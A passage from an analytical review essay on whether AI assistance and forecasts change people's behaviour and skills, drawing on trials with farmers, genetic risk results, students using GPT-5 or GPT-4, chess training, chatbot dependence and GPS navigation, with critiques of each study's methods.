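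Better evidence that farmers act on forecasts comes from older trials. The Innovation Commission (2025), an expert body hosted by the University of Chicago, reports that farmers changed their behaviour in five of six randomized trials. In Pakistan, farmers were less likely to irrigate or spray pesticide when a forecast predicted heavy rain. How early the forecast arrives also matters. Many Indian farmers used to hear that the monsoon had reached the southern tip of the country and then wait until it reached them. By then it may be too late to change a crop or plant more land, Amir Jina says in the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. Two weeks' notice from an AI system therefore gives a farmer fewer options than the 40 days in the Telangana trial.

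One farmer told PxD, "I will rely on the information shared by scientists in the future." Such reliance may be less of a deskilling risk than it sounds, because in Telangana most farmers who had any forecast before the trial got it from other farmers. An AI forecast may mainly replace neighbours' opinions, which is a smaller loss than giving up one's own judgement.

### Genetic risk and the fear of fatalism

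A DNA test showing that someone has an increased risk of a disease is a forecast about that person, and it raises much the same worry as a discouraging forecast from a chatbot. People tend to think of genetic diseases as harder to control, so a high-risk result might convince them that changing their habits is pointless. Some researchers hoped instead that such a personal warning would get people to stop smoking.

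*The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) tested both ideas by pooling 18 trials. Each trial gave some adults a disease risk estimate based on their DNA, and gave others no estimate or one based on other information, such as family history. People can lower their risk of all the diseases studied, such as lung cancer and type 2 diabetes, by changing their behaviour.

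| Behaviour | Trials | People | Pooled effect of the DNA result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 6 | 2,663 | odds ratio 0.92 |
| Eating better | 7 | 1,784 | +0.12 standard deviations |
| Physical activity | 6 | 1,704 | −0.03 standard deviations |
| Attending screening or support programmes | 2 | 891 | −0.04 standard deviations |
| Drinking less alcohol | 3 | 239 | +0.07 standard deviations |

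Slightly fewer people stopped smoking after a DNA result (odds ratio below 1). None of the effects was statistically significant, although the one on diet came close (p = 0.05). The five trials that measured motivation found no effect on it, and the few that measured depression or anxiety found no harm.

Hollands and colleagues conclude that their findings support neither the hope that DNA results motivate people to change their behaviour nor the fear that they make people fatalistic. That is fair, but the estimates are less precise for some behaviours than others. For smoking, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of quitting runs from 0.63 to 1.35. If 10% of smokers would have quit without a DNA result, the interval is compatible with about 6.5% to 13% quitting with one, so a moderate fatalistic effect remains possible. The interval for physical activity is much narrower. Only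 four of the 18 trials had a low risk of bias, and most relied on people's own reports of their behaviour.

One of the better trials, reported in *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk*, used activity monitors to follow 569 middle-aged adults in the east of England. Eight weeks after learning their risk of diabetes, participants were no more or less active than those who had received only lifestyle advice. Hollands and colleagues seem to have included the trial in their review before it was published.

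The average could still hide opposite reactions, as it did among the farmers, if people with a high-risk result gave up and people with a low-risk result felt encouraged. Hollands and colleagues compared the two groups and found no clear difference in five of six analyses. The exception came from a single trial on Alzheimer's disease, in which people who learned that they carried a risk variant were more likely to report changing their medication or vitamins, which is the opposite of a fatalistic response.

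*The effect of communicating the genetic risk of cardiometabolic disorders*, a later review with some additional trials, also found no improvement in diet or exercise. In a separate study described in *Paving the way to better population health through personalised nutrition*, more than 1,900 employees of health and technology companies bought a test of their whole genome. Six months later, their anxiety, fat intake and exercise had not changed, even though they believed that lifestyle affects the risk of diseases such as diabetes.

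There is less direct evidence on people's beliefs about themselves. *Psychosocial Effects of Receiving Genome-Wide Polygenic Risk Information* reports that earlier studies on diabetes and heart disease found no adverse effects, but notes that there were few of them. The findings on mental health are less reassuring. In *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*, Vogel, Barthel and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which people who received genetic feedback about depression became less confident that they could regulate their emotions, and this confidence may itself matter for mental health.

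### False results with real effects

Some forecasts about the body can partly cause what they predict. *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk* (2018) reports two experiments by Bradley Turnwald, Alia Crum and colleagues. They tested people's DNA and had 116 people run on a treadmill and 107 eat a meal. A week later, they gave each person a genetic result, which they had chosen at random, and had them repeat the task.

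Runners who read that they had a gene for poor exercise capacity stopped sooner than they had the week before, and their lungs worked less efficiently, while those who read that they had the protective gene ran about as well as before. In a meal experiment, people who believed they were protected from obesity produced two and a half times as much of a hormone that signals fullness, while those given bad news about their genes barely changed, according to Stanford University's *Stanford researchers found that receiving genetic information can alter a person’s risk* (2018). Some of these differences were larger than the differences between people who really had different versions of the gene.

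The participants held the false belief for only about an hour, so the experiments can't show whether the effect would have lasted for months. In a similar study of stress, Vogel and colleagues gave 76 healthy young adults a false DNA result, then put them through a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of two stern observers. People who believed they were genetically prone to stress were more worried and restless than the others, but their stress hormones, heart rate and blood pressure did not differ significantly. Vogel and colleagues had calculated that 24 people per group would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but the study could have missed a smaller one. A group given bad news about diabetes did not show the extra worry, so people seemed to react to the subject of the forecast rather than to bad news in general.

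These results fit the self-fulfilling prophecy better than the pooled trials do, perhaps because the researchers measured different things. A runner on a treadmill decides moment by moment whether to go on, and a belief about her own limits can affect that decision directly. Stopping smoking takes months, and over that time a leaflet about a gene is only one influence alongside cravings, friends and habit. An AI forecast repeated every week would be more like the treadmill test than the leaflet, but none of these studies repeated a forecast in that way.

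### Students and patients rated by an algorithm

In the late 2000s Purdue University in Indiana introduced Course Signals, which used an algorithm to predict students' chance of success in each course and showed them the result as a green, yellow or red light. Kimberly Arnold and Matthew Pistilli reported in 2012 that students who had taken two or more courses with the lights were much more likely to stay at the university. But students who stay longer have more chances to take such courses, so this pattern could appear even if the lights had no effect. In 2013 Alfred Essa showed this with a simulation in which giving students chocolates at random appeared to keep them enrolled.

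Wisconsin's state schools use a machine-learning system that predicts which pupils will fail to graduate on time and gives the forecasts to staff. Juan Perdomo and colleagues found in 2023 that it ranked pupils by risk accurately, but they could not rule out that it had no effect on graduation. Much of the risk depended on which school and district a pupil was in. A teacher who learns that a pupil is at high risk because the whole school is poor still knows little about how to help that pupil.

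Hospitals also tend to send forecasts to staff. In a trial that Christopher Manz and colleagues published in 2020, cancer doctors received lists of the patients whom a machine-learning model rated most likely to die within six months, with prompts to talk to them about their wishes. Most patients on such a list could still expect to live longer than six months. These conversations became several times more common but remained rare. A patient may gain more say over her care this way without ever seeing the forecast. The trial counted conversations, so it does not show whether patients felt they had more say.

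### When a forecast changes the best choice

The farmers responded strongly and most recipients of DNA results did not, although both groups could do something about the outcome. The difference may be that the farmers' best choice depended on the forecast. Suppose, with invented figures, that planting an extra field of cotton earns a farmer $300 if the rain is early and loses $200 if it is late, and that she thinks both equally likely. Without a forecast she should plant, because she expects to gain

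0.5 × $300 − 0.5 × $200 = $50.

With a forecast that is right 73% of the time, she plants if it predicts early rain, because she expects to make 0.73 × $300 − 0.27 × $200 = $165. If it predicts late rain, she leaves the field empty, because she would expect planting to bring 0.27 × $300 − 0.73 × $200 = −$65. The two predictions are equally likely, so she expects $82.50 on average, and the forecast is worth $32.50 to her.

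For a smoker, by contrast, stopping is the best choice whether a test puts her risk of lung cancer at 12% or 18%, so the result doesn't help her decide what to do. It could help only by motivating her, and the pooled trials suggest that it rarely does. More specific results may help more. *Paving the way to better population health through personalised nutrition* contrasts the general risk estimates with a trial in which people learned that they carried a gene variant that makes salt more harmful to them, and reported eating less salt a year later. That result told them which part of their diet to change, though Hollands and colleagues, who included the trial in their review, thought there were too few like it to draw a conclusion.

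Two features of the monsoon trial may not carry over to AI forecasts. First, an organisation that had worked in the region for 50 years told farmers how often the forecast had been right, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about her career rarely learns how often it has been right on such questions. Second, what farmers do doesn't change a rain forecast, but the student's unconditional 30% forecast already includes a guess about whether she will study. She already knew that studying would help, so, much like the smoker who received a DNA result, she learns little about what to do. A forecast that she will probably pass the section on probability but fail the one on regression would be more like the farmers' forecast, because it would change which chapter she studies tonight.

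## Trials that vary or remove AI help

Researchers can test how AI help affects people's own abilities by giving it to some people and then taking it away. Bandura's account predicts that people who hand over their work will do worse alone and give up sooner. Most of the trials used schoolwork, puzzles or chess, so they don't test the effect of forecasts directly. But someone who lets a chatbot work out what will happen and what to do about it is also handing over work.

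### Fractions with and without GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. Just over half of them had a chat assistant in a sidebar, powered by OpenAI's GPT-5. It already had the solution to every problem, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant, and everyone tried three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

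People who had AI help earlier solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 73% and skipped 11%.

A flaw in the selection of participants inflated these gaps. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, because they wanted only people who could do basic fractions. In the AI group, though, people who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying. The exclusions, which also covered people who failed an attention check, removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group (25%) but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%). Suppose that the AI group had as many weak participants to begin with, that those who stayed in solved 20% of the test problems, and that everyone else matched the control group's 73%. The AI group's average would then be about

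0.77 × 73% + 0.23 × 20% ≈ 61%,

even if using AI had no effect at all. On these invented but plausible figures, selection explains 12 of the 16 points.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and designed a second experiment to avoid it, with 667 people. Everyone first solved three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people based on that pretest. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared before the test just as the AI did. A third experiment, with 201 people, used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college admission test. People answered five questions with or without the AI and then three alone.

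| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment gives the best estimate of the effect on fractions. The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 points but was still significant (p = 0.020), while the gap in skipping was not (p = 0.24). Both gaps were significant in the reading experiment, but that experiment was the smallest of the three and also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip.

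In both fraction experiments, the first of the three test problems repeated one from practice. People in the control group had worked on it themselves, while many in the AI group had let GPT-5 do it. A test with new numbers might have produced a smaller gap between the groups.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Sebastian Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run in August 2026 with 704 people in the United Kingdom. (Steven Maier, of the dog experiments, is a different researcher.) People who practised without AI solved 65% of six new fraction problems, compared with 62% for those who practised with an ordinary AI assistant. Individual scores varied so much that a 3-point gap between groups of about 140 could easily be chance. The assistant gave guidance unless people asked outright for the answer, and the researchers had told everyone that the test would be without AI. Either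 may have kept people working at the problems.

### Answers and hints

At the end of their second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had mainly used the assistant. Sixty-one percent said they had used it to get answers, 27% said to get hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. People who asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group.

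People chose how to use the AI, so differences between the groups could reflect the people in them rather than the effects of the AI. Those who never used it solved 89% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group. The AI can hardly explain that gap, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated, even though all the groups had similar scores on the three easy pretest problems.

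Random assignment allows a rough check on how much of this shortfall the AI caused. If the AI harmed only the people who asked for answers, then that 61% of the AI group produced the whole 6-point gap, and they lost an average of 6/0.61 ≈ 10 points. They scored 77 − 65 = 12 points below the control group, so about 10 points of their shortfall would be an effect of the AI, and about 2 would come from their being weaker to begin with.

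*Borrowed or kept?* describes an experiment in which some participants had to adopt AI output during a writing session, while others had to commit to their own position before consulting the AI. Twenty minutes later, those who had adopted the AI's output reasoned worse on their own than people who had never used it, but those who had committed to a position first did not.

Maier and colleagues tried to change how people used the assistant without restricting it. After each practice problem, some participants read a short note on how they had used the AI, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for in their understanding. The note did not tell them what to do next. It roughly halved the odds of requesting a full answer. People who received it solved roughly 65% of the test problems, compared with 60% for the others who had AI, and did about as well as people who had practised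 without AI. Other participants earned 10 points for a correct answer they had worked out themselves and 1 point for one they had asked for. The points had no cash value and made no clear difference.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in the right order. For 20 minutes, some of them could give up a few points to have an AI reveal one object's position, and some had to give up fewer points than others. After the AI was removed, all groups placed objects equally accurately, but people who had been able to get help for fewer points took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for people who had never had AI help. The number of requests did not predict how much people improved once the researchers accounted for how long they had worked on each puzzle before asking. People who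 worked longer before asking improved more, but they had chosen to do so, and more able or determined people may make that choice more often. The same caution applies to *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), which describes two studies in which people who kept thinking for themselves while using AI did better when they later worked without it.

Asking an AI to predict an outcome resembles asking for the answer to a problem, while asking what the outcome depends on is more like asking for a hint, because the person still has to apply it to her own case. None of these trials tested whether the difference between getting answers and getting hints carries over from fractions to personal decisions.

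### What skipping a problem measures

Liu and colleagues treat the skip rate as a clear measure of persistence, "independent of ability", because people lost nothing by guessing wrong. But someone who doesn't know how to begin has more reason to skip, so lost ability will also raise the skip rate.

Flat pay also complicates the results. A commenter on *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026), a blog post about a chess trial, asks why people who earn about $3 however they perform would want to think hard, especially after someone has encouraged them to use AI and then taken it away. Flat pay can't explain the gap by itself, because the control group was paid the same way. But it does mean that mild annoyance at losing the AI could have been enough to make people skip problems, since skipping didn't reduce their pay and let them finish sooner. The AI group had been told in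 the instructions that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, but not when.

The differences are also small in absolute terms. In the second experiment, people in the AI group skipped an average of about 0.3 of the three test problems, compared with about 0.2 in the control group.

Skipping explains less than half of the gap in scores. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of all the test problems and attempted 80%, so it got 71% of its attempts right. The control group solved 73% and attempted 89%, so it got 82% right. In the second experiment, the AI group got 79% of its attempts right and the control group 83%. If the AI group had skipped as often as it did but matched the control group's accuracy on the rest, it would have solved about 66% of the problems in the first experiment and 75% in the second. Skipping would then account for about 7 of the 16 points between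 the groups in the first experiment and 2 or 3 of the 6 in the second. The true share is probably lower still, because people tend to skip problems they would have got wrong.

### Learned helplessness or lost practice

Liu's participants did not have the experience that produces learned helplessness, though people who give up after losing their AI may look helpless. Maier and Seligman define that experience as one in which nothing a person does changes the outcome. Liu's participants got a correct solution whenever they asked for one, and when they worked alone, their answers were right or wrong depending on what they did. Like Hiroto's students who could stop the tone by pressing a button, they had control over the outcome, so the original theory predicts that the AI group should not have become helpless.

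The revised theory fits somewhat better, because if people have to learn that their actions make a difference, the AI group had fewer chances to learn it. But the theory concerns prolonged unpleasant events, and a dozen fraction problems on a website are at most mildly annoying.

A simpler explanation is that the AI group got less practice. The control group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many in the AI group had copied answers. That would explain why the AI group made more mistakes even on problems they attempted, and why people who asked for hints did about as well as the control group.

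Liu and colleagues propose two other explanations. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect tasks to take seconds, so ordinary effort feels excessive. They may also miss the chance to discover what they can do, and so lack the self-knowledge that keeps people trying. The second explanation is close to Bandura's concept of self-efficacy, but Liu and colleagues did not ask participants how capable they felt.

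A follow-up could help separate these explanations by testing people on an unrelated task, such as word puzzles. If people had only lost practice with fractions, they should persist normally on the puzzles. If they had come to expect quick answers, they should skip more puzzles too, and the effect should fade after a day or so of ordinary work. To test for helplessness, researchers would also need a group whose assistant gave useless replies whatever people typed.

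### Twelve weeks with a chess tutor

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani followed 216 members of chess clubs through 12 weeks of online training. Everyone used the same app, which alerted players when a position contained an especially good move but didn't reveal the move until they had played. One randomly chosen group also had a button that showed the best move on demand, a tip that contains an implicit forecast. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the button was the only difference between the groups.

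Players who could ask for AI help on demand improved by 30% and the others by 64%, one of the researchers writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The gap was still there in tests weeks after the training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's magazine. Asking for help hurt learning when positions were difficult but within the player's reach, and made little difference when they were very easy or very hard.

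Players with a button for requesting moves asked for about five per game in the first week and 11 in the last, although many recognised that this would hurt their learning. They played 24% fewer training games than the other group, and many said that using the button reduced their sense of accomplishment. One said, "I want to think for myself, not use the button." Glessmer notes that when asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the players with the button chose to have no tips at all.

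These players had more choice than the others about when to get help, but they ended up less skilled. The researchers did not measure felt control directly, but the players' comments suggest that having a choice did not make them feel in control of how they used the help. More motivated players lost less, but stronger players did not lose less than beginners.

Both groups had AI alerts, so the trial shows the effect of the button, not of AI in general. Players on the platform, with or without the button, improved more than club members outside the study, but that comparison was not randomized.

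Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier trial with roughly 1,000 high-school students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Unlike the chess players, these students did not notice the harm, according to Maier and colleagues. A GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of solutions prevented the loss.

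### When people learn more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite at Middlebury College in Vermont. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, they gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write a 500-word essay on it. About half could use any AI tool, and the rest only traditional sources. Everyone then took a short test and, about a week later, took a longer test and wrote a second essay, all without AI.

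Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the other group, which averaged 56.3% (p = 0.034). A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their first essays were hardly better than the other group's, but the essays they wrote alone a week later were clearer and more relevant. These results are less certain because the first test had only five questions and students in the AI group broke its rules more often, though Contractor and Reyes calculate that the rule-breaking explains at most a modest part of the gain.

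The results again depended on how students used the AI. Contractor and Reyes classified 49% of the AI users as "augmentation" users, who mainly asked for explanations, and 32% as "automation" users, who had it draft their essays. The augmentation users' test gains lasted. The automation users produced better essays with the AI, but the improvement did not carry over to essays they wrote alone. As in Liu's second experiment, students chose for themselves how to use the AI.

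Students did not feel that they had learned more. They rated their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10, and the average rose by about three points in both groups during the session, with a difference of 0.02 points between them. In Shaw and Nave's experiments with reasoning puzzles, AI raised people's confidence more than their scores. Together with the high-school trial, where students did not notice a real loss, these results suggest that how capable people feel is a poor guide to whether AI has made them more capable. When asked directly, however, the Middlebury students who had used AI judged its effect on their scores fairly accurately.

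Contractor and Reyes also compare their results with those of 13 other randomized experiments and report an average learning gain of 0.18 standard deviations. They argue that learning tended to fall where AI could do the practice for students and rise where it acted as a coach. This may explain much of the conflict between the Middlebury and fraction results, since students can learn how gene editing works by reading a good explanation but get better at fractions by doing them.

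The delay before testing may also matter. *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment by André Barcaui in which students who relied on ChatGPT to study new material tended to remember less weeks later. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a trial in which people answered questions about a work problem immediately after solving it with or without AI. Those who had AI help did no worse, and less educated participants did slightly better, but nobody had to solve a new problem alone.

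Judging by these trials, people would probably learn most from a forecast that comes with reasons they can use. If a chatbot explains to the bookkeeper why maths teachers find jobs more easily than history teachers, she may judge her chances at the next vacancy better herself, whereas she will have to ask again if it only gives her a figure of 45%.

### Four weeks with a chatbot, two weeks without

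Few trials have followed everyday chatbot use for longer than one session. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they chose. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

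The researchers measured emotional dependence, meaning distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was only 1.45 after the first week. At equal daily use, people who talked by voice ended the trial slightly less dependent than people who typed, by 0.07 points with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the expressive one. People given personal topics were slightly less dependent than people who chose their own. Among heavy users, though, non-personal topics, which are closer to how people use a general assistant, were associated with greater dependence.

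People who spent more time with the chatbot also became more dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable. The researchers did not assign the amount of time, so dependence may equally have led to longer use. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT made people more dependent than they would have been without it. The researchers did not measure people's sense of control or planning.

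The most direct evidence on felt control comes from a trial that took AI away from people who already used it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They paid about half of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and detected ChatGPT messages sent from other devices. Participants completed a standard questionnaire on basic psychological needs, including autonomy (feeling free to choose what one does) and competence (feeling capable). These are close to, but not the same as, felt control and self-efficacy.

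At the end of the two weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in autonomy or competence. Two weeks later, when everyone could use AI again, people who had abstained for longer scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on both. After correction for the number of outcomes tested, the difference was fairly clear for competence (adjusted p = 0.022) and borderline for autonomy (adjusted p = 0.050).

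If AI use itself lowers felt control, this pattern is odd, because the difference should be largest while people are going without AI. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such effects may take longer than two weeks to develop. People may also have gained confidence from finding they could cope without AI, or they may have used it more selectively afterwards. They reported using it less, but the usage logs some of them shared showed no significant difference between the groups.

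Dropout may also have contributed, since about 76% of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group. By the rule n = 16/d², a trial with roughly 220 people per group can reliably detect differences of about 0.27 standard deviations or more, although adjusting for people's initial scores, as the researchers did, lowers that threshold. A difference of 0.18 is therefore suggestive but needs replication. The trial also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, and those people may have been the most reliant on it.

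Some participants who went without AI turned to other people for help instead of relying only on themselves, exchanging one form of proxy control for another. In about 8% of the comments on how their social lives had changed, participants described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. They were also less lonely than the one-day group.

### Removing help from planning

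No trial appears to have given people an AI system that plans, schedules or forecasts for them and then tested how well they plan or forecast without it. The closest evidence comes from an experiment with simpler aids, from students' study habits and from pilots.

In *Get the unbalance right*, Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026) asked people to plan the shortest route between several places on a map, visiting some of them in a fixed order. The planning aid was a pen for marking the map in the first experiment and a map that highlighted the places to visit in the second. The researchers say nobody had previously tested what happens when people lose this kind of aid.

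After losing the highlighting in the second experiment, people took about 260 seconds per map, compared with 218 seconds for people who had never had it (p = 0.025). They also found the task harder and more effortful than the other group did, which fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that easy tasks change how effortful later ones feel. Their routes were about 18% longer than the shortest possible, compared with 14% for the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. People with better working memory adapted more easily. These aids made planning easier but still left people to choose the route, whereas a chatbot can supply the whole plan.

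Two school trials come closer to testing how AI affects planning, though neither tested students' planning without AI. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports two five-week experiments with 387 high-school physics students. In the first, students had to use an AI recommendation system. High achievers' self-regulated learning, which includes how students plan and monitor their own study, fell by about half a standard deviation, and their physics results did not improve. Low achievers who received hints from the AI improved by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Both groups were small, since the experiment had only 121 students.

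*Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* describes a study by Casner and colleagues that suggests which skills may fade over a longer period. The pilots in the study had learned to fly by hand but had then relied on automation for most of their careers. Their manual control was rusty but largely intact. They had much more trouble keeping track of the next steps, making planned changes to the route and recognising instrument failures. These are the skills the bookkeeper needs when the exam date moves and the chatbot is unavailable. The pilots had not been assigned to automation at random.

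## Long-term studies of GPS and clinical AI

Trials lasting a few weeks cannot show what happens to people who hand over a skill for years. Navigation apps, commonly called GPS, offer better evidence because drivers have relied on them since the 2000s. These apps forecast traffic and arrival times, choose a route from those forecasts and change it when a road closes, so the driver has little need to anticipate or plan. A chatbot that plans a career change does much the same over a longer period. Researchers have also asked GPS users how well they can find their way and how anxious navigating makes them. Their answers are a closer measure of felt control than most of the evidence on chatbots.

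### Fifty drivers in Montreal

For *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) estimated how many hours 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, had used GPS in their lives. The drivers then explored two virtual mazes without GPS. In one, 12 paths led away from a central platform, and the drivers learned which path in each of six pairs held an object. Then the researchers paired the paths differently. Drivers who had learned where each object lay among the surrounding landmarks could still find it, but those who had learned a rule, such as going left at the pyramids, tended to choose the wrong path. In the other maze, the drivers also drew a map from memory.

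Drivers with more hours of GPS use drew poorer maps (r = −0.22), noticed fewer landmarks (r = −0.26) and relied less on landmarks to remember the layout (r = −0.20). The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation two measures have in common, which is about 5% for r = −0.22. Heavy and light users learned the two mazes at about the same speed.

Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had got worse, relative to the others, at adapting to the rearranged paths (r = −0.68, 95% confidence interval −0.91 to −0.10) and at drawing the map (r = −0.52). They had not planned the retest, and many of the original drivers had left the city. With 13 people and two control variables, an ordinary two-sided test requires a correlation of about 0.60 for statistical significance, so the map-drawing result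 would fall short.

The researchers calculated 55 correlations between GPS habits and navigation across the two sessions, and 16 were significant by their one-sided criterion. About three would be expected by chance, but many of the measures overlap, so a single chance result could produce several significant correlations. The study is reasonable evidence that heavy GPS users navigate slightly worse without GPS, and weak evidence that their navigation declines over time.

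### Does GPS weaken navigation, or do weak navigators choose GPS?

Heavy GPS users might navigate worse because their skills have faded from lack of practice, or because poor navigators use GPS more. Topete, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *How is GPS used?* that both could be true. People who doubt their ability may rely on GPS, practise less and get worse, much as Bandura expected of people who hand over tasks they doubt they can do.

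Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use came before poor navigation. They reason that if poor navigators had turned to GPS to compensate, the heaviest users should have rated their own sense of direction lowest, but GPS use was unrelated to these ratings (r = 0.07). People who used GPS more during the three years also did not report a worsening sense of direction.

This argument works only if people know how well they navigate, and the maze results suggest that these drivers did not. Their self-ratings were unrelated to their performance in one maze. In the other, people who thought they had a good sense of direction learned faster but then made more mistakes when the paths changed. The three-year comparison is also too imprecise to rule out either a strong negative or a strong positive correlation, since its confidence interval runs from −0.92 to 0.98. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong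 conclusions.

Experiments can separate the two explanations by assigning people to use GPS. Miola, Muffato and colleagues, in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies, 11 of them experiments, and pooled the results of 18:

| Outcome | Pooled correlation with GPS use (95% interval) | Experiments in which GPS users did better / the same / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the surroundings | −0.18 (−0.28 to −0.08) | 2 / 2 / 2 |
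| Finding the way | 0.07 (−0.28 to 0.41) | 6 / 1 / 2 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 (−0.39 to −0.12) | none |

The pooled correlations mix experiments with surveys, so they cannot show cause and effect. Results from the experiments alone are mixed on whether people learn less about a place when GPS guides them. In one of the two that found they do (Ishikawa et al., 2008), people walked six routes in a city. Those who used GPS were worse at pointing back to the start and sketching the route than those who had first walked it with a guide.

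Most of the navigation experiments measured people while they were using GPS, so the six favourable results mainly show that the tool works. Even the 2008 experiment shows only that people may learn less about a place when they follow directions through it. It does not show deskilling, which would mean that they become worse at learning new places.

Fajnerová and colleagues (2018) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing deskilling. They compared people who used GPS for three months with people who had no aid, and afterwards the two groups did equally well at judging directions and finding their way without a marked route. Miola and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias, so it is weak evidence that GPS is harmless, but no experiment in their review had people use GPS for longer.

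Surveys and tests of whether GPS reliance is linked to actual navigation ability have also produced conflicting results. Miola and colleagues count *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2022) as finding a negative link. In that study, 108 Chinese students looked for a building on a rotated map. Those who felt more dependent on GPS were no slower or less accurate. They moved their eyes around more during the search, but this correlation was not significant after correction for multiple tests. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) found no association between GPS reliance and spatial navigation.

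*GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports a similar pattern among healthy older adults. Those who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests. This fits the idea that people use GPS because they lack confidence rather than ability. But these drivers may have learned to navigate long before GPS was common, in which case they would show little harm even if GPS stops younger people from learning.

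In *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?*, He, Protzko and colleagues (2021) compared generations by surveying 1,065 adults of all ages. They concluded that their results were consistent with the concern that relying on GPS makes it harder for younger adults to develop navigation skills and makes them more anxious. However, the survey relied on self-reports. Younger adults also have less experience of finding their way, so a difference between age groups may not come from GPS.

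### Sense of direction

A self-rated sense of direction is a kind of self-efficacy because it is a belief about what one can do. Topete and colleagues compared it with four ways of using GPS among 249 people, whose average age was under 20. Sixty-one of them also took a test without GPS, in which they followed routes around a virtual campus, then pointed to its buildings and placed them on a map. The table shows the correlations.

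| Use of GPS | Sense of direction | Spatial anxiety | Test without GPS (61 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-by-turn directions | −0.46 | 0.34 | −0.23 |
| Finding a petrol station or similar stop | −0.28 | 0.26 | −0.23 |
| Looking at the route beforehand | −0.19 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Time and traffic estimates | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Feeling dependent on GPS in general | −0.56 | 0.43 | −0.34 |

The difference between these uses of GPS matters for AI forecasts. An estimate of time and traffic is a forecast that drivers can use in their own planning, and it gives them information they couldn't get from knowing the streets, whereas turn-by-turn directions do the planning for them. People who relied on those directions rated their sense of direction much lower, while the link with time and traffic estimates was weak and not significant after correction. People used the estimates more than any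 other function and used all four functions less on familiar routes, so most of them were using GPS to fill gaps in what they knew.

In the test without GPS, only general dependence was significantly linked to performance (p = 0.008). With 61 people, Topete and colleagues could easily have missed a modest link between performance and turn-by-turn directions.

How people use GPS directions may also matter. In *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024), people who used GPS to orient themselves felt more dependent on it but scored higher on a map test. Feeling dependent on a tool is therefore not a reliable sign of having lost the skill.

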